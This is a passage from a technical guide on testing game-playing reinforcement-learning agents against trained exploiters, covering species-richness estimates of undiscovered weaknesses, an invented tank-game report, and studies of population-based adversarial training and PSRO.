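where f₀ is the estimated number still missing. If two weaknesses are missing, another 20 runs should find about 1.2 of them. If the bias-corrected estimate of 0.5 is right, they should find about 0.5. At 10 GPU-days a run, the developer would therefore pay somewhere between 160 and 410 GPU-days for each new weakness.

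All these figures depend on the rule for telling weaknesses apart. The table shows three ways of sorting the same 20 runs.

| Sorting | Times each weakness was found | Chance of a new one | Chao1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12, 4, 2, 1, 1 | 10% | 7 |
| Two rarest merged | 12, 4, 2, 2 | 0% | 4 |
| The one found twice split in two | 12, 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 20% | 12 |

Merging two weaknesses lowers the estimated total from 7 to 4, and splitting one raises it from 7 to 12, so the tester should decide what counts as a single weakness before she starts counting. The estimate of 12 uses the bias-corrected version because f₂ is zero.

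### How precise the estimate is

Böhme cites a proof that the mean squared error of the Good–Turing estimate is less than 1/n. With 63.6 million test inputs, the typical error is therefore below about 0.01 percentage points. With 20 exploiters, the proof guarantees only that the typical error is below about 22 points, which is of little use when the estimate is 10%.

An estimate of zero does not mean that every strategy has been found. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026) trained 20 agents with different seeds to score goals in the ice hockey video game NHL 26. Nine settled on a snapshot and eleven on a backhand shot, all from similar positions. No strategy appeared only once, so the Good–Turing estimate is 0% and Chao1 gives a total of two, but a third strategy could still exist.

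A tester can get a safer figure by splitting the runs in advance. She lists the weaknesses found in the first ten runs, then counts how many of the other ten find one that isn't on the list. If none do, the chance that a further run would find something new is below 26%, with 95% confidence. If one does, the limit is 39%. Getting the limit below 5% would take 59 runs in a row with nothing new.

The tester should not stop as soon as the Good–Turing estimate is low, because choosing when to stop by the estimate introduces selection bias again. For the agent whose three weaknesses turn up with probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, suppose she stops once the estimate falls below 5%. After two runs, there is an 82% chance that both have found the same weakness, which makes the estimate zero, so she stops. That weakness is almost always the most common one, in which case the next run would have a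 10% chance of finding another.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) address this in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* with a method that recalculates an upper limit on the chance of a new failure after every test. All the limits in the sequence are correct together with a chosen probability, such as 95%, so the tester can check the result after each run and stop at any time. On records of real coding-agent sessions, the method gave lower limits than a standard Good–Turing limit that is valid only for a number of tests fixed in advance. One of their definitions of a new failure, a failure that no existing repair would prevent, also suits exploiters. The method cannot make up for a shortage of runs, since even a test of fixed length needs those 59 runs to reach 5%.

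### When the estimates do not apply

These estimates assume that the runs are independent and that each weakness has the same chance of turning up in every run. Novelty pressure deliberately breaks these assumptions. If it works perfectly, five runs find five different weaknesses. Good–Turing then gives a 100% chance that the next run finds a new one, and bias-corrected Chao1 gives a total of 15, even if the agent has only five weaknesses. Blocking known exploits between runs has the same effect. Starting every run from the same earlier exploiter causes the opposite error, because the runs keep finding the weakness that exploiter already used and the list looks complete.

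Böhme faced a milder form of this problem, because many fuzzers concentrate on inputs similar to those that have already revealed something new. He found that the estimates still became more accurate as the tests went on, because discoveries slow down and the fuzzer then changes its behaviour less. But early estimates could be well off. In his example, a fuzzer explored routes through the code of an image-processing library. From his counts, Chao1 gives about 6,370 routes after 12 hours and 5,200 after 24. After a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 and the estimate was 5,408. The fuzzer tried nearly a billion inputs in that week, whereas testers rarely train more than a few dozen exploiters, and novelty pressure does not fade in the same way.

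Li, Hays and colleagues extend their method to tests that do not match real use, if the tester knows how the two differ. The extension doesn't help when exploiters are trained with a novelty reward, because nobody knows how much that reward changes the chance of finding each weakness.

A tester who wants both variety and an estimate can set aside a batch of plain, independent runs for the estimate. Or she can treat a whole sequence of novelty-seeking runs as one test, restart the sequence from scratch several times, and count how many sequences found each weakness. Böhme describes a version of the statistics in which one test can reveal several species. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* repeated its sequential method this way only twice, with ten runs per sequence. Two repetitions are enough to notice a large difference between sequences but far too few for an estimate.

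Even with independent runs, the estimates cover only weaknesses that the method can reach. Böhme makes the same point about fuzzers, comparing them to a net that cannot catch species smaller than its mesh. A poker exploiter that can only fold or call will never find a weakness that takes a large bet to exploit, and repeating the run a thousand times will make its short list of weaknesses look complete. In Go, someone who started every run from a cyclic exploiter and counted all cyclic attacks as one weakness would have estimated almost no chance of finding another. But a run from a different starting point found the gift attack.

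The estimates also predict what the tester's next training run will find rather than what the agent's next opponent will try. A weakness found in 1% of training runs may be the first thing a curious human tries.

### An example report

The following report is invented. The target agent plays a two-player tank game in which neither side has an advantage, and the exploiters start from random play.

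| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Runs attempted | 24, independent, with different seeds and the same settings |
| Runs that failed | 4, which never won more than 5% of their games |
| Spread | The other 20 won between 56% and 83%; the median of all 24 was 71% |
| Compute | 240 GPU-days for the exploiters, 40 for hardening |
| Selection rule | Every exploiter played 1,000 games; the best one for each weakness then played 10,000 fresh games |
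| Bound | The highest win rate in the fresh games was 81.9%. With a margin of 1.5 points for five comparisons, exploitability is at least 30.4 percentage points, at 95% confidence |
| How weaknesses were told apart | An expert sorted the exploits into five groups, and the developer hardened one copy of the agent against the best exploiter in each. Every copy held its own group below 20%, and the other groups kept winning |
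| Chance that the next run finds a new weakness | 8% (2 of 24). One of the last 12 runs found a weakness that the first 12 had missed, which gives an upper limit of 34% at 95% confidence |
| Estimated total | 7 by Chao1, 5.5 by the bias-corrected version |
| Not tested | Other starting points, other rewards, human opponents |

The report should include the failed runs because the method would otherwise seem more reliable than it is. Including them also changes the estimate, since the 10% figure (2 of 20) counts only successful runs, and a tester starting another run does not know in advance whether it will succeed. Anyone comparing this agent with another also needs to know how much compute was used, because a longer search may find a stronger exploiter.

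A second table lists the weaknesses, with the win rate of the best exploiter for each in its fresh games.

| Weakness | Runs that found it | Win rate | Cost of hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves its base empty to chase a scout | 4 | 81.9% | 11 GPU-days |
| Does not turn round when attacked from behind | 12 | 73.6% | 5 GPU-days |
| Fires all its shells at decoys | 2 | 66.2% | 6 GPU-days |
| Stops defending when ahead near the end | 1 | 62.8% | 14 GPU-days |
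| Gets stuck in corners | 1 | 58.1% | 4 GPU-days |

A developer who wants to lower the worst case has to fix the empty base first. If she has only 5 GPU-days before release, she can instead fix the weakness to attacks from behind. That doesn't change the bound, but it removes the exploit that half of the runs found.

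## Does training against many exploiters make an agent harder to beat?

Developers can use exploiters to train an agent as well as to test it. Training an agent against one exploiter usually stops that exploiter, but the next one often still wins, as happened through nine rounds of such training with KataGo. Training against many exploiters is supposed to leave the next one fewer ways to win. The best test is to freeze the finished agent and train new exploiters against it, because the agent has already learned to deal with the ones it trained against.

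### Why one exploiter is a poor teacher

Suppose an agent always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors. Its exploiter learns to play paper, so the agent switches to scissors. The exploiter then switches to rock, the agent to paper, and the exploiter to scissors, which brings the agent back to rock. After each switch the agent wins every game against its current exploiter, so its training record looks excellent. But a best response would win every game against the agent at every stage, so its exploitability never falls below 1 on the scale from −1 to +1.

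Keeping the old exploiters as opponents stops the agent from forgetting how to beat them, but it can still leave the agent exploitable. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, every policy scores 0 on average against opponents that play rock, paper and scissors equally often, so training doesn't favor an even mixture over always playing rock. Many games are less finely balanced, and a single policy may handle many exploiters well.

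### Robots in the wind

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that learns to walk east while an attacker controls the wind. If the attacker always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may fall over when the wind stops. Adding randomness to the attacker's policy hardly helps, because attackers in this kind of training usually draw their actions from a bell curve. If the curve is narrow, the robot can still lean against the wind, and if it is wide, the gusts cancel out. Neither teaches the robot to expect a strong, steady wind from an unknown side. Two attackers can teach this if one blows from the north, the other blows from the south, and the robot faces one of them at random in each episode.

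The researchers tested the idea on three simulated robots. The attackers added forces to the robot's motor commands, up to a quarter of the robot's own maximum. The attackers differed only in their random starting weights and the chance events of training, and nothing in training rewarded novelty. The researchers then removed the attackers and tested each robot with eight combinations of friction on different parts of its body, none of which it had met in training. The table gives the average reward over these tests and ten training runs.

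| Robot | No attacker | One attacker | Three attackers | Five attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Four-legged ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

Training against three attackers instead of one raised the hopper's reward by 75%. The best population raised the half-cheetah's reward by 13% and the ant's by only 2%, and the ant did no better with five attackers than with one. In a further test with up to eleven attackers, the hopper did best with three. Total training was the same in every version, so each attacker in a larger population got less practice. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that this is why the hopper did worse with more than three attackers, but they did not confirm it.

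These tests measure how well a robot copes with unfamiliar friction, not how badly an opponent can beat it. For the hopper, the researchers also tested agents against attackers from other training runs. Agents trained with one attacker did far worse against these than against their own, while agents trained with three still performed well. This is better evidence, but the attackers had learned to beat other agents, and those trained in groups of three may have been weaker. Vinitsky and colleagues describe their agents as robust to new adversaries, although they trained no attackers against the finished agents.

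### Fresh exploiters in Laser Tag

In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) trained agents against populations of opponents that differed only in their random seeds. Training alternated between the agent and its opponents, and every opponent trained for as many steps as the agent. For each population size, they trained five agents for 25 million steps each. They then froze each agent and trained three new exploiters against it, each for up to 50 million steps.

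In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score points by hitting each other with a beam. The average exploiter took fewer than 15 million steps to get ahead of the comparison agents, which learned by ordinary self-play. It needed almost twice as long against agents trained with 80 opponents. Agents trained with 20, 40 or 60 opponents generally fell in between, although the results were noisy.

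It therefore took more training to beat the population-trained agents, but the average exploiter eventually beat them too. Against the self-play agents, the average exploiter got worse after about 20 million training steps, so the self-play agents looked more robust by the end. Czempin and Gleave suspect that training against these agents was unstable. A tester can avoid the decline by keeping the best saved copy of each exploiter, so the decline is not evidence that an agent is hard to beat.

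Results also varied widely between runs, especially for self-play, which produced some agents that were hard to exploit and others that were easy. The population-trained agents were more consistent, which might matter to a developer who can train only one agent. But training with 80 opponents took 81 times as much computation as self-play, and the paper doesn't compare it with training 81 self-play agents and keeping the most robust one.

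In the other game, Simple Push, a defender knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and an aggressor has to work it out by watching. At first, no exploiter did better than the ordinary self-play opponent. Czempin and Gleave then let the players send each other messages that had no effect on the game. A perfect aggressor would ignore them, but exploiters playing the defender used them to confuse the aggressors and earned almost twice as much reward as self-play defenders.

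Training the aggressor against two defenders largely removed this weakness. New exploiters had to train for at least as many steps as the aggressor had before they did better against it than its training opponents, and even after 50 million steps their advantage was small. Populations of 4, 8 and 16 defenders were no better than two. Because the two roles have separate policies in this game, self-play amounts to training against one opponent, so this is a fairly direct comparison of one opponent with two. However, the exploit may have been unusually easy to fix, because facing two defenders with different messages gives the aggressor a good reason to ignore their messages.

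Czempin and Gleave think the number of opponents an agent needs depends on how many broad strategies the game allows. Simple Push has only a handful, while Laser Tag allows more variation. Czempin and Gleave also ask whether fewer opponents would be enough if training pushed those opponents to differ from one another. Neither of these early experiments tested that.

### One learned exploiter, four or a growing pool

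In the resource-sharing game described earlier, Savcı trained some teams against a fixed script that always claims the resource and others in a six-round league. Each round of the league added a newly trained exploiter to the pool, then retrained the team against all the exploiters so far. He tested every frozen team with a fresh exploiter and measured the exploiter's take as a multiple of its fair share.

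| Share wasted when several agents claim | Trained against the script | Trained against the growing pool |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.90 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 2.03 | 1.36 |
| 70% | 2.06 | 1.51 |
| 90% | 2.24 | 1.20 |

The pool was better than the script at every level, with no overlap between the 95% confidence intervals. But the pool differs from the script both in having many opponents and in having opponents that learn. Savcı separated these effects by also training teams against one exploiter that kept learning, and against four. With 30% waste, fresh exploiters took about 1.48 times their fair share whichever of the three methods he had used. With 50% waste, the averages ranged from 1.18 to 1.46, and their confidence intervals overlapped. The gain therefore seems to come from training against an opponent that learns, and one such opponent worked about as well as many.

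The league teams also trained for longer than the teams that faced the script (7,200 updates compared with 3,000). This probably does not explain the gain, because the teams that faced four exploiters did equally well with 3,000 updates. Savcı still recommends the pool, arguing that results with a single learning exploiter varied too much between runs when little was wasted. The evidence for this is weak because each method had only five runs, and he did not repeat the comparison at 70% or 90% waste.

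Training against the pool also left the teams vulnerable to the script that always claims. When waste was high, that script took far more than the fresh exploiters did.

### Policy-space response oracles

Savcı's league is a version of policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Space Response Oracles*, trace it to the double oracle algorithm of 2003, which solves a large game by working on a small part of it and adding strategies as needed. PSRO uses reinforcement learning to find those strategies. For a two-player game, it works as follows:

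1. Start with one or a few policies for each player.
2. Play every policy of one player against every policy of the other, and record the average scores in a payoff matrix. This matrix defines the restricted game, in which each player may choose only from the listed policies.
3. Choose a mixture of policies for each player, usually an equilibrium of the restricted game, meaning that neither player could gain by switching to another listed policy.
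4. Freeze the mixtures and train a new policy for each player to beat the other's mixture.
5. Add the new policies to the lists and return to step 2. Stop when the new policies gain almost nothing or the computing budget runs out.

The new policy in step 4 is an exploiter of the opponent's current mixture. In a symmetric game, both players can share one list, so the next exploiter has to beat a mixture that may include this one.

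If step 4 always finds a best response and the game has finitely many strategies, PSRO with equilibrium mixtures eventually reaches an equilibrium of the full game, though it may have to add every strategy first. In a large game, training finds only approximate best responses. When no new policy gains anything against the mixture, the researcher knows only that her exploiters could not beat it with the available computation.

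Playing the equilibrium of the restricted game can also be a bad idea before PSRO finishes. Suppose PSRO starts with only rock, then adds the best response, paper. The equilibrium is now to always play paper, which loses to scissors. Once PSRO adds scissors, the equilibrium mixes all three equally, and no strategy beats it.

The exploitability of the restricted equilibrium is therefore 1, then 1 again, then 0. Yet the population with rock and paper already allows something better. If the player chooses paper two-thirds of the time and rock one-third, scissors wins 2/3 of games and loses 1/3, for an average of 1/3. Paper also scores 1/3 against this mixture, and rock does worse. No other mixture of rock and paper has a lower exploitability. The lowest value that any mixture of a population can achieve is called its population exploitability:

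population exploitability of P = min over mixtures σ of P of [exploitability of σ].

| Policies in the population | Equilibrium of the restricted game | Exploitability of that equilibrium | Population exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | 1 | 1 |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | 1 | 1/3 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | 0 | 0 |

### What diversity is supposed to lower

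Papers on PSRO often report that diversity lowers exploitability, meaning that a more varied population gives the defender a better mixture to play. This is easily confused with the claim that varied exploiters measure the exploitability of one fixed agent more accurately.

In the rock-paper-scissors example, the final mixture has an exploitability of 0, but each of its three members still loses every game to a best response. If a tester freezes the agent that always plays rock, its exploitability stays at 1 however varied the PSRO population becomes. Varied exploiters can at most raise the tester's lower bound on that exploitability, whereas varied policies on the defender's side can lower the exploitability of the mixture.

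The low figure also applies only if the developer deploys the mixture, drawing a policy at random before every game without revealing which one. If she releases only the strongest policy, or uses the same one for a whole series of games, an opponent can learn to exploit it.

In a large game, a trained exploiter gives only a lower bound on a mixture's exploitability, as it does for a single agent. To compare two PSRO methods, a researcher should therefore train new exploiters against each final mixture, using the same amount of training for both.

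### Training one learner on a mixture of past exploiters

In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the ideas behind PSRO to make a single agent harder to beat. Their agent starts each series of matches with a random policy and revises it after every match. They train the rule that makes these revisions, then freeze it.

Hardening takes six rounds after an initial stage of training. In each round, an exploiter trains against the current rule and sees the agent's current policy before every match. Every earlier version of the rule then plays every exploiter so far, and these results determine the mixture of exploiters against which the best of those versions scores as low as possible. An exploiter that an earlier version already handled well gets little weight, unless it helps against another version. The rule then trains against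 this mixture for 30% of the time, and against copies of itself, simple learners and fixed strategies for the rest. Only the last version is deployed, so the results describe one learning agent.

Each frozen rule was tested against a new exploiter, trained for twice as many iterations as the exploiters used in hardening. In repeated matching pennies, one player wins a point if two coins match and the other wins it if they differ. Hardening reduced the rule's measured exploitability in this game from 0.376 to 0.144, which means the exploiter's share of rounds won fell from roughly 69% to 57%. Exploitability fell in all ten runs. The hardened rule also beat all six existing learning methods it faced, compared with three before hardening.

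In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate, the result was less clear. The exploiter's advantage fell from 0.106 to 0.078, but the 95% confidence interval includes no change. The advantage here is measured against what the strategy tit-for-tat earns, because a game where both players can gain has no fixed value to subtract.

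These figures do not show that many exploiters are better than one. They compare the rule with itself before 1,200 further training steps, which also introduced new fixed strategies and a wider range of simple learners. To measure the mixture's effect, Lee and colleagues would need to give another copy of the earlier rule the same training but with only the latest exploiter. Each rule also faced only one fresh exploiter in the exploitability test, so some of the bounds may be loose.

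### Variety that does not help

Even a defender who deploys a mixture can add variety that doesn't help. Bighashdel and colleagues list five diversity measures meant to enlarge the gamescape, the range of results that mixtures of a population can produce. These include the determinantal measure of Perez-Nieves and colleagues and the measures of Liu and colleagues. In 2023 Yao and colleagues pointed out that a larger gamescape does not necessarily bring the population closer to equilibrium.

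This can happen in an invented version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move, surrender, which loses three points to each of the others. Suppose the population contains rock and paper. Scissors scores −1 against rock and +1 against paper, while surrender scores −3 against both. The scores for scissors are 2.1 away from the nearest scores that a mixture of rock and paper can produce, and those for surrender are 3.6 away, so a measure based on this distance ranks surrender higher. But adding surrender leaves the population exploitability at 1/3, because using it would only make a mixture worse, while adding scissors reduces it to 0.

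In practice, most of these methods also reward the new policy for its score against the current mixture, which here always plays paper. Scissors scores 1 against paper and surrender scores −3, so these methods choose surrender only if the weight on diversity is above about 2.7. This weight is as hard to choose as the weight on novelty rewards.

Yao and colleagues proposed judging populations by their population exploitability, and rewarding new policies for how far their play is from every mixture of the existing ones. In the example, scissors and surrender are equally new by this measure, so the choice depends on the score, which is higher for scissors. If one population's mixtures include all of another's, its population exploitability cannot be higher, because it is the minimum over a larger set of mixtures. But it may be equal, since even a useless move adds new mixtures.

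In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use population exploitability directly to decide which strategies to add. They first prove that methods can be extremely slow if they choose their mixtures from the restricted payoff matrix alone. For any such method, there is a game with N strategies in which it either never reaches equilibrium or has to add all N strategies first. If an equilibrium of that game uses only S strategies, a method that knows more about the full game can reach equilibrium in at most S + 2 additions. With 100 strategies and an equilibrium that uses three of them, this means at most 5 additions instead of 99. Each game in the proof is built to defeat a particular method, so these methods may do much better in ordinary games.

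Zhang and colleagues' own method trains several candidate policies, each against a different mixture of the current population. It then estimates what the population exploitability would be after adding each candidate. It adds the candidate with the lowest estimate, along with the exploiter it trained to make that estimate. In the example with surrender, it would compare a population exploitability of 0 after adding scissors with 1/3 after adding surrender, and choose scissors without needing a weight for diversity. They report lower exploitability than earlier versions of PSRO for the same number of training games. However, if an exploiter fails to find the weakness in the new mixture, the estimate for that candidate will be too low, and the method may choose the wrong candidate.
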